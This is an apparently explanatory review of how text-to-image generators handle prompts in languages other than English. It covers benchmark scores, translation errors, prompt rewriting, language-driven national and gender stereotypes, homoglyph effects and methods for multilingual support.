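DALL-E Mega is a larger version of DALL-E mini. CogView 2 was trained on Chinese captions, so its images for the Chinese words are the reference images in its row. AltDiffusion is a version of Stable Diffusion that uses the multilingual AltCLIP text encoder.

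DALL-E Mega and Stable Diffusion 1.4 did far worse in other languages than in English, especially in those written in non-Latin scripts. DALL-E 2 scored only six points lower in Spanish and seven lower in German than in English, and AltDiffusion did nearly as well in Chinese and Japanese as in Spanish.

The English column measures how similar a model's pictures of the same thing are to each other, not how well the model understands English. DALL-E 2 scores lower than Stable Diffusion 1.4 in this column, but the two are about level on Wc (27 and 26), so DALL-E 2 probably just draws more varied pictures.

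### What would unrelated pictures score?

DALL-E 2's score of 44 in Chinese could mean that it drew the right thing most of the time or hardly ever. We can't tell which without knowing the score for two unrelated pictures, which Saxon and Wang don't state. That score is unlikely to be zero, because even a photo of a dog and a photo of a truck have something in common.

The table allows a rough estimate of how each model scores when its pictures are unrelated to the prompt. CogView 2 scored between 37 and 42 in all six languages other than Chinese. If it understood almost nothing in any of them, its unrelated pictures score around 40. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged only 24 in Hebrew, so its score for unrelated pictures can't be much higher than that. CogView 2's 39 in German may therefore be no better than chance, even though Stable Diffusion's 40 reflects some real success.

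One can correct for this by calculating how much of the distance between the floor and the English score a language covers:

(score − floor) / (English score − floor)

With a floor of 24, Stable Diffusion 1.4 covers 49% of the distance in Spanish, 36% in German and 4% in Chinese. DALL-E 2's result depends heavily on the floor. With its Hebrew score of 36 as the floor, it covers 76% in Spanish and 32% in Chinese. With a floor of 24, it covers 84% and 54%.

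The distinctiveness measure nearly provides the missing number because it compares pictures of different nouns, but Saxon and Wang show it only as histograms.

DALL-E 2 looks better on Wc, the other correctness score. Its cross-consistency falls from 61 in English to 42 in Indonesian, but its Wc falls only from 27 to 25, and its Wc in Chinese is also 25. CogView 2 gets about 20 in languages it doesn't know, so 25 is well above chance. DALL-E 2 probably drew the right object for many Indonesian and Chinese words, but in a style or setting that differed from its English pictures, which lowers cross-consistency.

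### How models fail

Saxon and Wang describe three kinds of failure. Combining their measures should tell them apart:

| Failure | Pictures for the word resemble each other | They resemble pictures for other words | They resemble the English pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consistent picture | no | usually not | no |
| A consistent wrong picture | yes | no | no |
| One generic scene for every word | yes | yes | no |

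DALL-E 2 produced no consistent picture for "prince", even in English, so the noun was a poor choice for the test. It drew portraits, toys and dogs, perhaps because "Prince" is also a musician's name and a popular name for pets.

DALL-E mini and DALL-E Mega consistently misinterpreted some Japanese words, drawing people for "dog" and green landscapes for "airplane". The text encoder had evidently linked each word to the wrong concept. DALL-E 2 made a similar mistake with the Chinese word for "ticket", but only in some of the pictures.

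The third kind of failure was most common in Hebrew. DALL-E 2, DALL-E Mega and Stable Diffusion 2 drew outdoor scenes that looked vaguely like Israel when given the Hebrew words for "dog", "airplane" and "face". DALL-E 2 also drew desert or Mediterranean scenery for the Hebrew word for "eye", though that word also means "spring" and appears in place names such as Ein Gedi, so its double meaning could explain that result.

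Saxon and Wang suspect that the training data contained too few Hebrew captions to be representative. Many of those captions probably describe photos taken in Israel, so a model could link Hebrew letters in general to such scenes before it learns any particular word. Similarly, DALL-E 2 drew a French town for the invented name "Beaussoncour". When a prompt is about people, such links can lead to stereotypes.

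CogView 2 also produced mostly wrong pictures for prompts in languages other than Chinese, but it rarely produced the same scene for every word.

### Why do languages with the same script succeed on the same words?

Saxon and Wang also compared languages noun by noun. If a model could draw a noun from the Spanish word, it could usually draw it from the German and Indonesian words too. Chinese and Japanese scores were also correlated, but Spanish and Japanese scores were less so.

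Spanish and Indonesian aren't related languages, but both use the Latin alphabet and have adopted many of the same international words. "Guitar" is "guitarra" in Spanish, "Gitarre" in German and "gitar" in Indonesian, and Stable Diffusion 2 drew guitars from the Indonesian word. CoCo-CroLa's word list also includes identically spelled words such as "hotel" and "pizza". Babel-ImageNet excludes such words, so CoCo-CroLa probably makes models look better at these languages than Babel-ImageNet does. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, including the one for "snow", so a caption in one language can teach the model a word in the other.

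A follow-up study gives more direct evidence that spelling matters. *Lost in Translation?* (Saxon, Luo and colleagues, 2024) replaced 50 doubtful translations and measured how each word's cross-consistency changed. Replacing the Spanish "emparedado" (sandwich) with "sándwich" raised the score by 0.52 in Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.25 in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Replacing "pájaro" with "ave", another Spanish word for "bird", lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's score by 0.44, nearly the whole gap between its English and Hebrew averages. This may be because "ave" is also an English abbreviation for "avenue". AltDiffusion, whose encoder was trained on Spanish, handled both words about equally well. The older models, then, could handle one Spanish word for an object well and a synonym poorly.

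Part of the correlation between languages may come from differences between the models. Saxon and Wang pooled the results of all nine models, and a model that does well in Spanish tends to do well in German too. Calculating the correlation separately for each model would show how much depends on the individual words.

Sharing a script with English matters less once an encoder has learned several languages. AltDiffusion scored 55 in Chinese and Japanese, which were among its training languages, but only 43 in Indonesian, which is written in the Latin alphabet but was not one of them.

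### From single nouns to whole sentences

People rarely ask for a photograph of a single object, so Saxon and Wang also tried two longer prompts, "a bird using a keyboard in the snow" and "a dog made of fire standing on the moon". They translated both into Spanish and Japanese and gave them to DALL-E Mega, AltDiffusion and Stable Diffusion. They counted a model as having failed on a noun if the noun's cross-consistency was below 0.5 and its Wc was below 25. If a model had failed on a noun in one language, it also failed on the sentence containing that noun in the same language.

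This makes sense because the generator works from the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. If the tokens for "snow" carry no information about snow, the generator can only infer it from the rest of the prompt, and "a bird using a keyboard" doesn't suggest snow.

A model that can draw a bird, a keyboard and snow separately may still fail to show the bird using the keyboard. Saxon and Wang point out that the model also has to handle verbs and combine objects correctly, which CoCo-CroLa doesn't test.

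A test of two sentences is only a pilot study, and its thresholds are crude. Unrelated pictures seem to score about 40 for one model and at most 24 for another, so a threshold of 0.5 can't be equally strict for both. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 46 for cross-consistency and 23 for Wc in Spanish, so a Spanish noun with average scores would count as missing.

### Wrong translations and an English-leaning judge

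Saxon and Wang translated the nouns with four commercial translation services and the BabelNet dictionary. Saxon and colleagues had proficient speakers check the translations, and the speakers questioned 4.7% of those in Spanish, 8.8% in Chinese and 12.9% in Japanese.

Some translations were wrong. "Rock" was translated into Japanese as the music, "table" into Chinese as a table of figures, and "kid" into Spanish as "cabrito", a young goat. Other choices were matters of taste, such as whether to use a formal or informal word for "father". The Spanish "llama" is a correct translation of "flame", but it looks like the English name of an animal. Stable Diffusion's scores fell slightly when "llama" was replaced with "flama".

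The errors affect the scores for individual nouns but barely change the averages. Corrections lowered some scores and raised others, and together the published changes move AltDiffusion's average by less than half a point out of 100 in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Saxon and colleagues didn't check the German, Hebrew and Indonesian lists in the same way, though they noticed that the Hebrew list also used a word for the wrong kind of rock.

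They also found that a better translation helps only if the model knows the language. For each correction, they used a text encoder to measure how much closer the word came to the English meaning, and they also measured how much the pictures improved. The correlation between the two was between 0.73 and 0.90 for AltDiffusion. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 0.38 in Spanish, 0.12 in Japanese and 0.02 in Chinese.

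Because Saxon and colleagues had only 50 real corrections, they added an artificial test. They replaced each German, Indonesian and Hebrew noun with ten random nouns from the same language, so one Indonesian prompt for "eye" contained the word for "teacher" instead. Restoring the right word again helped most in languages that the model handled well. The test must have produced many scores for unrelated pictures, which could have provided the missing baseline, but they report how the scores changed rather than an average for the wrong words.

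CLIP scores images poorly in some respects. The Japanese word first used for "bike" meant a motorcycle, and AltDiffusion drew motorcycles. Replacing it with the word for "bicycle" raised the score by only about 0.02, so CLIP hardly distinguished between the two. Saxon and Wang also note that CLIP's mostly English training data could bias the scores, and that people in different countries may expect different pictures of things like faces. A model that drew a Japanese house from the Japanese word for "house" would probably lose points for not drawing an American one.

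Comparing pictures with other pictures, or with an English word, at least avoids relying on CLIP to interpret the foreign prompt. *BAFIS* (2026), a study of how image generators portray occupations, found that CLIP scored pictures made from German prompts as closer to the English version of the prompt than to the German prompt itself. The generators had received only the German text, so the mismatch probably arose because CLIP handles English better. A low score against a German prompt could therefore reflect CLIP's weakness in German rather than the generator's.

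It is also unclear which languages some models were trained on. Saxon and Wang list Stable Diffusion 1.4 as trained without a language filter, but the follow-up study describes its training data as the English part of a LAION collection. This affects how to interpret its Spanish score of 46, because a model trained only on the English part would have had far fewer Spanish captions to learn from.

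Saxon and Wang's table of models does not list German as a training language for AltDiffusion, but their text does. The table is probably right, because Chen and colleagues did not train AltCLIP on German and AltDiffusion's German score is ten points below its Spanish one. Researchers who reuse these results should check the listed training languages against the model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models.

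### PaMuk-Bench: seven languages and newer models

*PAMUK-BENCH* (Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues, 2026) tested whole sentences and translated them more carefully. The researchers translated 10,200 English prompts, almost all captions of ordinary photographs, into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian. Proficient speakers wrote or corrected 81% of the translations. The researchers accepted the rest without review because at least three of six machine translations were identical.

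The four generators tested differ mainly in their text encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) uses CLIP, PixArt-Sigma (2024) uses T5, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2024) uses both. Scale-RAE (2026) uses Qwen, a multilingual language model.

They then fine-tuned each generator for each language, which means that they continued its training on a small amount of new data. The table gives the scores before and after, on 2,080 prompts that they had kept out of the training. CLIPScore is 100 times the cosine similarity between a picture and the English caption:

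| Language | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PixArt-Sigma | Scale-RAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.1 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 26.6 |
| French | 22.3 → 25.0 | 25.1 → 25.8 | 23.5 → 25.4 | 23.5 → 25.9 |
| Italian | 20.3 → 24.1 | 23.5 → 25.3 | 22.1 → 25.2 | 21.2 → 25.7 |
| Danish | 15.9 → 21.7 | 19.4 → 23.7 | 19.2 → 24.8 | 16.5 → 25.4 |
| Romanian | 15.4 → 21.3 | 19.0 → 23.4 | 17.7 → 24.6 | 17.6 → 25.4 |
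| Arabic | 6.4 → 16.0 | 6.8 → 17.4 | 4.9 → 19.4 | 12.3 → 25.2 |
| Hindi | 5.8 → 15.2 | 7.4 → 18.6 | 6.2 → 23.2 | 11.4 → 25.0 |
| Average without English | 14.3 → 20.5 | 16.8 → 22.4 | 15.6 → 23.8 | 17.1 → 25.4 |

As in CoCo-CroLa, the script made a large difference. Before fine-tuning, all four models did best in French, followed by Italian, and did far worse in Arabic and Hindi. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was no better than version 1.5 in English, but it gained about three points or more in each of the four European languages and less than two in Arabic and Hindi.

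The Arabic and Hindi scores call for some caution. For PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the researchers rewrote these prompts in Latin letters. T5 has hardly any tokens for other scripts, so this gave the models text they could process, but few people would type a Hindi prompt that way. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Scale-RAE received the original scripts, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the other two.

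Having suitable tokens doesn't guarantee understanding either. T5's developers built its vocabulary to cover Romanian but not Italian or Danish. PixArt-Sigma, which relies on T5 alone, still did worse in Romanian than in Italian or Danish.

Scale-RAE's scores before fine-tuning are surprisingly low given that Qwen already handles many languages. It did about twice as well as the others in Arabic and Hindi but worse than Stable Diffusion 3.5 in all four European languages. A language model may be able to match an Arabic sentence to its English translation, but the generator still needs similar embeddings for both.

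To improve results in other languages, the researchers fine-tuned only the text encoder or language model in PixArt-Sigma, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Scale-RAE, leaving the image generator unchanged. They trained it to give the same output for a foreign prompt as for its English version, a method similar to distillation. Training on about 8,000 prompts per language raised Scale-RAE's average from 17.1 to 25.4, close to its English score of 26.6. The generator could evidently already produce the scenes, and the problem was how the encoder represented the foreign text.

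The other three measures, which predict how much people would like a picture, also improved for every model. On HPSv2.1, one of these measures, PixArt-Sigma scored 29.7 in English and an average of 21.1 in the other languages. Fine-tuning raised that average to 28.1. But these measures also compared the picture with the English caption, and nobody rated the new pictures.

The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection of photo captions and were much alike. The models also learned to copy the English model's pictures, so a fine-tuned model may draw the same kitchen from a Romanian prompt as from an English one.

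### How well do the latest systems do?

There is much less evidence about the leading commercial systems, none of which is among the four models in PaMuk-Bench. According to *SoS* (2026), most text-to-image models don't advertise support for more than one language. The tests used to compare new models often cover few languages. *UniGenBench++* (2025) checks ten aspects of how well a picture matches its prompt, but only in English and Chinese. *NeoBabel* (2025) extended two popular English tests to Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian, using machine translations checked by people.

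In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) set out to compare the cultural values in pictures that more recent models made from English, Chinese, Hindi and Thai prompts. In preliminary tests, the models that anyone can download (HiDream-O1, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4) followed Hindi and Thai prompts less reliably than English and Chinese ones. For "a married couple spending their leisure time", HiDream-O1 drew a suitable couple when prompted in English or Chinese, but not in Thai or Hindi.

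As a result, the researchers used Hindi and Thai with only three commercial systems: GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and MAI-Image-2.6-Flash. This suggests the commercial systems did better, but Lyu and colleagues give no error rates for either group. HiDream-O1 made these pictures without its optional prompt refiner, a language model that first rewrites the prompt and might have helped with Hindi and Thai.

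Commercial systems usually rewrite prompts before generating an image, and users often can't see this step or turn it off. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, sent 8,960 prompts in 15 languages to three systems and collected the rewritten versions. DALL-E 3, tested in January 2025, and Imagen 4, tested in March 2026, returned every prompt in English. GPT-Image-1.5, tested in April 2026, returned 52.6% in other languages. About 84% of the original prompts weren't in English, so GPT-Image-1.5 must have translated over a third of those into English.

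If a system translates a Hindi prompt into English before passing it to the image generator, a correct picture is no evidence that the generator has linked Hindi words to images. The translation makes little difference to the user as long as the picture is right. It would explain why DALL-E 3 was an exception in *BAFIS*, where its pictures from German prompts matched the English wording especially well.

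Users may also want a picture to reflect the culture of the prompt's language, as well as follow the prompt correctly. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) reports that prompts in different languages often produce culturally neutral or English-biased pictures. CoCo-CroLa would give such pictures higher scores, because it compares every picture with one made from an English prompt.

Urman and colleagues gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to two models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, to separate the effect of rewriting from that of the generator. They used only English prompts because they were studying cultural bias and wanted to exclude the effect of language. The same comparison with Hindi or Thai prompts would show how much a commercial system's performance in those languages depends on translation.

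## Why does a foreign prompt sometimes produce a national stereotype?

A text encoder can recognise that a prompt is in Finnish without having learned what the words mean. The letter "ä" and common word endings occur in a large share of Finnish captions, but the word for "accountant" may occur in only a handful. If the pictures paired with Finnish captions share a feature, the encoder can learn to link that feature to Finnish long before it learns most of the words.

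The contrastive loss favors associating a language with the images its captions often accompany. If Finnish captions accompany snowy forests more often than other captions do, an encoder that can't interpret a particular Finnish caption can still improve its chances of matching the right image by placing the caption near images of snowy forests. Nguyen and colleagues found such differences between images with English captions and those with non-English captions.

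Classifier-free guidance probably exaggerates the stereotype, because it strengthens the prompt's effect. If the embedding contains little more than "this is Finnish", guidance pushes the image toward whatever distinguishes pictures with Finnish captions from other pictures. A subject that appears in a modest share of those pictures could then dominate the generated ones. This could also explain the Israeli-looking landscapes that DALL-E 2 generated for Hebrew nouns and the French town it generated for an invented name.

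### Measuring language against meaning

In *SoS* ("surface over semantics"), Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) tested whether a picture depends more on a prompt's language or on its meaning. They combined 171 cultural identities with three nouns ("person", "woman" and "man") and three phrasings to make 1,539 prompts, such as "A photo of a German woman". Native speakers translated the prompts into 13 other languages. Seven models released between 2022 and 2024 each generated one picture for every prompt in every language, about 150,000 in all.

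In most of these prompts, the language and the meaning point to different countries. A Finnish prompt for a German woman should produce a German woman, so anything typically Finnish in the picture probably comes from the prompt's language.

To measure this, Holtermann and colleagues turned every picture into a CLIP embedding and calculated two kinds of average. The average for an identity, such as German, covers the pictures from all prompts that name it, in any language. The average for a language covers the pictures from all prompts in that language, whatever identity they name. Both include the pictures from all seven models. The score for a picture is

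score = (cosine similarity with the average for its identity) − (cosine similarity with the average for its language)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model draws a woman in a snowy forest from the Finnish prompt for a German woman. If the picture has a similarity of 0.61 with the average German picture and 0.72 with the average picture from Finnish prompts, its score is the difference, −0.11. A negative score means that the picture reflects the prompt's language more than its meaning. A picture of a woman in a Munich street might have similarities of 0.74 and 0.65, for a score of 0.09.

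Six of the seven models had a negative average. The study gives these means:

| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AltDiffusion | 0.05 |
| Kandinsky 3 | −0.007 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | −0.043 |
| SDXL | −0.048 |

The numbers are small partly because any two pictures of people have a lot in common, so both similarities tend to be high. A picture that resembles neither average will also score close to zero, so zero isn't a natural dividing line. Differences between models are more informative than the exact values.

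To check the score, three people with Chinese, German and Indian backgrounds looked at 450 of the pictures and chose the best match for each from five cultures: the one in the prompt, one associated with the prompt's language, and three picked at random. The score agreed with the majority in 74.0% of cases. A simpler method, which compares each picture with captions such as "A photo of a Finnish person", agreed in 78.2%.

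The simpler method was ahead only because of the English prompts, for which the new score was right only about half the time. Without those prompts, the new score agreed with the judges in 79.1% of cases, compared with 76.3% for the simpler method. When the new score indicated that a picture followed the language, it was correct 94.8% of the time. The judges often disagreed with one another, so no method could have matched them perfectly.

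Holtermann and colleagues call the influence of language strong if the median score for a model and language is in the lowest quarter of all such combinations. By this standard, every model except AltDiffusion was strongly influenced by at least two languages, and some by as many as six. Because about a quarter of the combinations will always count as strong, this definition identifies the languages where the effect is greatest but not how serious it is.

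AltDiffusion provides the best evidence that the effect comes from a model failing to understand the prompt's language. Its pictures mostly reflected the prompt's meaning, but with Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which were not among its training languages, they reflected the language more. Every prompt used the same encoder and generator, so differences between models can't explain the contrast.

Images of houses show a similar pattern to images of people. When the researchers asked for "a house a German person lives in" and its equivalents in seven of the languages, the scores for houses correlated at 0.88 with those for people.

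### Does the effect grow inside the text encoder?

The researchers also looked for the point in the text encoder where the language begins to dominate. They generated images from the output of every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3. Scores were mostly just below zero for early layers and clearly negative for later ones.

One explanation is that encoders work out meaning mainly in the later layers, and that an encoder with too little training in a language to do this falls back on features of the text that it does recognise, such as the script.

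However, the early layers often produced little more than visual noise, which can't look Finnish or German, so part of the growth may reflect the pictures becoming recognisable. A result from Kandinsky 3 is harder to explain this way. From layer 20 onwards, the scores for European languages moved back towards zero, while those for most Asian languages kept falling. This fits the idea that the later layers extract the meaning of familiar languages but not of unfamiliar ones.

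### Forests, deserts and blood

To find out what the pictures showed, Holtermann and colleagues had another AI model, Qwen2-VL, describe each one in words. They then searched for words that were unusually common for one language in one model. A person checked 300 of the pictures and confirmed 96.4% of the words. These are some of the results:

| Prompt language | Model | Recurring content | Share of pictures |
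|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | Stable Diffusion | trees | over 68% |
| Chinese | Kandinsky 2.1 | "blood" | 24.7% |
| Amharic | Stable Diffusion 3 | "arid", "sandy" or "bush" | over 20% |
| Hindi | AltDiffusion | "saree" | over 16% |

All of these prompts asked for a person, and only a few of the 171 identities had any connection with the prompt's language. A Finnish prompt might ask for a Brazilian man, for example, and Finnish prompts were as likely to name a place without pine forests as one with them.

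The blood is the most worrying result, because none of the prompts mentioned violence. Someone who makes a harmless request in Chinese may get a disturbing picture. Kandinsky 2.1's pictures from Japanese, Korean and Arabic prompts also often showed people with scars and blood. The study doesn't identify the cause. Film posters, comics or video games in the training data might be responsible, but that is a guess.

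Foreign prompts can also produce recurring imagery that isn't a national stereotype. When Kandinsky 3 received prompts in Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Amharic, words like "butterflies", "fantastical" and "dreamlike" appeared in over 30% of the descriptions of its images. Such images have nothing to do with the identity or the country, so this model's average of almost zero doesn't mean it balances language and meaning well.

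Holtermann and colleagues also compared the recurring words with a published list of stereotypes about each nationality. For FLUX.1 and Chinese prompts, they found 61.9% of the listed terms, the highest figure they highlight. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the list for Chinese people contains only 21 words, 13 of which were found. The list also includes "red", "thin", "bright", "girl" and "blonde", and a picture can match several of these without being a stereotype.

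The list also misses obvious clichés. Its only entry for Finnish people is "sauna", so the forests didn't count. None of the models produced saunas often enough to count either, so Finnish scored 0%.

### One foreign letter in an English prompt

A single foreign character can be enough to make a model produce national imagery. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced a single character in English prompts with a homoglyph, a character from another script that looks nearly the same. The Latin "o" and the Greek omicron, for example, look alike to a reader, but computers store them as different characters, so a tokenizer produces different tokens.

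With the prompt "A photo of an actress", DALL-E 2 drew women of various backgrounds. When the researchers replaced the "o" in "of" with a look-alike from the Korean, Arabic or Indian Oriya script, the women's faces, clothes and jewellery changed to match. A Greek capital alpha in "A city in bright sunshine" produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures looked like Athens.

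These pictures still showed an actress or a city, so the model had understood the English words. A script can therefore add national content to a picture whether or not the model understands the prompt.

Struppek and colleagues measured how much adding a foreign character to a Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompt increased the picture's similarity to a prompt that names the culture. As an invented example, if "A small town" gives a picture with a similarity of 0.20 to "A small Greek town" and adding an omicron raises this to 0.25, the increase is 25%. The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, while the Korean character strongly affected people's appearance. The Cyrillic letter had a smaller effect than the others.

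They traced the behaviour to CLIP's text encoder, which places single characters from the same script close together. The difference between two scripts even works as a direction in the embedding space:

new embedding = embedding of an English prompt + (embedding of Korean characters − embedding of Latin characters)

Stable Diffusion drew Korean-looking pictures from the new embedding, although the prompt contained only English. This is strong evidence that the encoder represents a prompt's script separately from its subject, and that the generator can turn the representation of the script into cultural details.

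The culture a model links to a letter depends on what the model has learned. The letter "ọ", which occurs in Vietnamese and in several African languages, made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African.

*Navigating Cultural Chasms* (Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues, 2023) tested letters with no meaning. Adding one Arabic, Russian or German letter to "a photo of a king" changed which country the king seemed to come from. A program also searched each alphabet for the most effective strings of one to ten letters. With Chinese characters and Hindi letters, these meaningless strings produced pictures that CLIP assigned to the right culture for all six subjects tested. Naming the nationality in English also worked for all six.

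Gibberish has no meaning to misunderstand, so the alphabet must have been responsible. But the test covered only six subjects, and the search relied on CLIP, which was also used to evaluate the results. With Russian letters, CLIP identified the culture for only half the subjects.

Struppek and colleagues describe how someone could misuse homoglyphs through a tool that offers to improve people's prompts but secretly inserts characters that lead to racist pictures. Blocking all non-Latin characters would prevent this, but it would also exclude everyone who writes in another script.

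Their alternative was to briefly retrain the text encoder so that a prompt with a look-alike character gets the same embedding as the ordinary prompt. This removed nearly all the effect for the five characters they treated, and image quality hardly changed. The effect can also fade without retraining in longer prompts, where other details determine more of the picture.

### Why multilingual encoders often show less of a culture

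Ventura and colleagues found that encoders with better knowledge of Arabic led to pictures that looked less Arabic. They tested six models in ten languages on 200 subjects such as "wedding", "food" and "king", and used CLIP to judge which culture the pictures for each language resembled most.

CLIP matched Stable Diffusion 2.1's images to the right culture in all ten languages, whether the prompt used a translated subject or named the nationality in English. For AltDiffusion, which has a multilingual encoder, CLIP matched the images correctly in eight languages with one type of prompt and five with the other. When AltDiffusion got the culture wrong on translated subjects, CLIP always classified its images as American or German.

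Their explanation is that multilingual training moves translations closer together. If the Arabic and English words for "wedding" have nearly the same embedding, little remains to indicate that the prompt was in Arabic. This fits AltDiffusion's positive score in the study by Holtermann and colleagues. It also fits a result from Struppek and colleagues, who tested whether characters from five scripts lie closer to words for the matching culture than to words for other cultures. The link was strong and statistically significant in the original CLIP but not in a multilingual version.

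Kandinsky 2.1's mean score was almost as low as SDXL's, even though one of its text encoders is based on XLM-R, like AltDiffusion's. A multilingual encoder therefore isn't always enough. The generator may also need training on prompts in the relevant languages, and Kandinsky 2.1 officially supports only Russian and English.

*Where Culture Fades* treats the lack of local content as a fault. The paper tested the multilingual models AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion with plain descriptions in 15 languages. For example, the prompt "a traditional building", written in Turkish, could produce a building with nothing Turkish about it.

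When the prompt included an explicit cultural description, two vision-language models could name the right language region for 44% of AltDiffusion's pictures and 36% of PEA-Diffusion's, far more than without one. The image models had evidently learned what the cultures look like but didn't use this knowledge unless the prompt included such a description.

Researchers traced much of this effect to a small group of neurons in one layer of PEA-Diffusion's text encoder. When they switched these neurons off, the share of recognisable pictures fell from 36% to 8%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 33%.

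In newer systems, the language of a prompt seems to have little influence on the values expressed in the pictures. Lyu and colleagues examined these values by giving six systems 960 everyday situations, such as a teacher talking with students. Pictures from all six tended towards equality over hierarchy, for example, and personal freedom over duty to a group. Translating the prompts from English into Chinese didn't reverse any of these tendencies in any system. Setting the scene in China had a larger effect, but it mostly changed how strong the tendencies were.

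However, this test didn't measure differences in clothes and buildings, which can be large even between pictures that express the same values. Prompt rewriting may also have removed some of the original language's influence.

In a commercial system, a stereotype may come from the language model that rewrites the prompt rather than from the image generator. When Urman and colleagues compared pictures from original and rewritten prompts, they found 13 to 15 descriptive words for each system that were significantly more common after rewriting, and only one or two that were less common. India was a partial exception, because the generators added bindis, dhotis and curry even without rewriting. Rewriting added marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal.

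### Gender stereotypes vary by language too

Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, tested whether the language of a prompt affects the gender of the people in the picture. They wrote prompts for 150 occupations and 20 character traits in nine languages. Five multilingual models, including AltDiffusion and the newer CogView4 and Lumina2, generated 100 portraits for each, more than 1.8 million in all. A classifier then labelled each face as male or female. The measure of bias is the average over all prompts of

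|share of faces labelled female − 0.5|

If 90 of 100 accountants look male, the bias for that prompt is 0.4 out of a maximum of 0.5. Choosing each face's gender by coin toss would give a bias of about 0.04, because 100 tosses rarely split exactly evenly. The researchers chose 50% as the target and acknowledge that other targets are possible.

All five models were biased in every language they supported, but the amount varied. Grammar explains some individual cases, such as one where the English word "lawyer" produced a woman, while translations that use the masculine form as the default produced men. But grammar doesn't explain the overall pattern. French and Spanish both have masculine and feminine nouns for occupations, yet the model MultiFusion was much more biased in Spanish. The models were also biased in Chinese and Korean, which have no grammatical gender.

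Rewording the prompts as descriptions, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", lowered the bias on average but didn't remove it. The models also needed about 10% more attempts to produce a visible face.

In German, some people write "Jurist\*in" to include lawyers of any gender. The tokenizer splits this into the masculine "Jurist", the star and the feminine ending "in". Apart from the star, these are the same tokens as in "Juristin", a female lawyer. Using the starred form often changed the person in the image from a man to a woman, but usually not from a woman to a man, so the models probably responded mainly to the feminine ending.

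AltDiffusion's pictures followed the prompt's language most in languages it hadn't learned, but Friedrich and colleagues measured the least gender bias in such languages, close to the level of a coin toss. The bias was low because the models often produced almost random pictures, sometimes needing thousands of attempts to get 100 faces, not because they were fairer. A model can associate Finnish with forests without understanding any Finnish, but it has to understand the word "accountant" to apply a gender stereotype about accountants.

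The effect of a prompt's language can also depend on the gender of the person requested. Holtermann and colleagues found that when the prompt asked for a woman, the language influenced the pictures more for Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, but less for Russian, Turkish and Finnish.

### When should a picture follow the language?

A model is sometimes right to match its images to the language of the prompt. A person who asks in Turkish for "a typical house" probably wants a house typical of Turkey. English prompts aren't culturally neutral either. Struppek and colleagues point out that models like DALL-E 2 favour Western, especially American, imagery by default, and they suggest that users could add a character from their own script to get images closer to their own culture.

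Holtermann and colleagues likewise argue that the right balance depends on the request. In their examples, the house of the president could reasonably vary with the prompt's language, but a medieval knight shouldn't. The language is a reasonable clue when the prompt leaves the country open, as "a typical house" does. But if a Finnish prompt asks for "a German woman" and the model puts her in a Finnish forest because of the language, it has overridden part of the request.

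Even when a prompt leaves cultural details open, they should be plausible. *Where Culture Fades* counts a cultural detail as appropriate only if it suits the context and appears about as often as in real life. Otherwise, it counts the detail as a stereotype. A wooden house would often pass this test for a Finnish prompt, but trees in more than two thirds of all portraits would fail it.

Language is also an imprecise guide to where someone lives. A Spanish prompt may come from Madrid, Mexico City or Los Angeles, and Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries. A model that always draws the same "Arabic" house will be wrong for most people who write in Arabic.

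Naming the country in the prompt solves this well in English, as Ventura and colleagues found with Stable Diffusion. But all the prompts in *SoS* named a cultural identity, and the pictures often followed the language anyway. People who write in a language the model handles poorly are the most likely to get an unwanted stereotype, and their requests for something else are also the least likely to be interpreted correctly.

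## Do newer image generators still need captions in many languages?

Image generators could produce better pictures from Hindi or Finnish prompts without more captions in those languages. A generator that works well in English only needs a component that converts the prompts into a form it already handles. This can be a translation program, a text encoder that gives equivalent Hindi and English sentences similar representations, or a language model that learned both languages from text. Developers can also train the generator itself on captions in several languages.

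### Translating the prompt into English

A system can support another language without new training by translating the prompt into English and passing it to an unchanged English generator. Urman and colleagues found that some commercial systems do this when they rewrite prompts. A developer can therefore accept Hindi prompts using a generator that was never trained on Hindi.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Translation-Enhanced Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation*, compared translation with a multilingual encoder. They trained a generator on English captions for about 75,000 photographs, using the distilled encoder M-CLIP. Then they either translated each foreign prompt into English or gave it to M-CLIP directly. For Chinese, they also trained new generators on machine translations of the same captions. The scores are FID values, which measure how far a collection of generated images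 departs from real ones, so lower is better:

| Method | Chinese | German | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions written by people | 14.35 | 16.68 | – |
| Prompt translated by Amazon Translate | 15.64 | 17.03 | 26.67 |
| Prompt translated by Marian, a free program | 15.90 | 17.31 | 27.23 |
| Foreign prompt given directly to M-CLIP | 15.57 | 16.98 | 25.78 |
| Generator trained on translated captions (best of four) | 14.64 | – | – |

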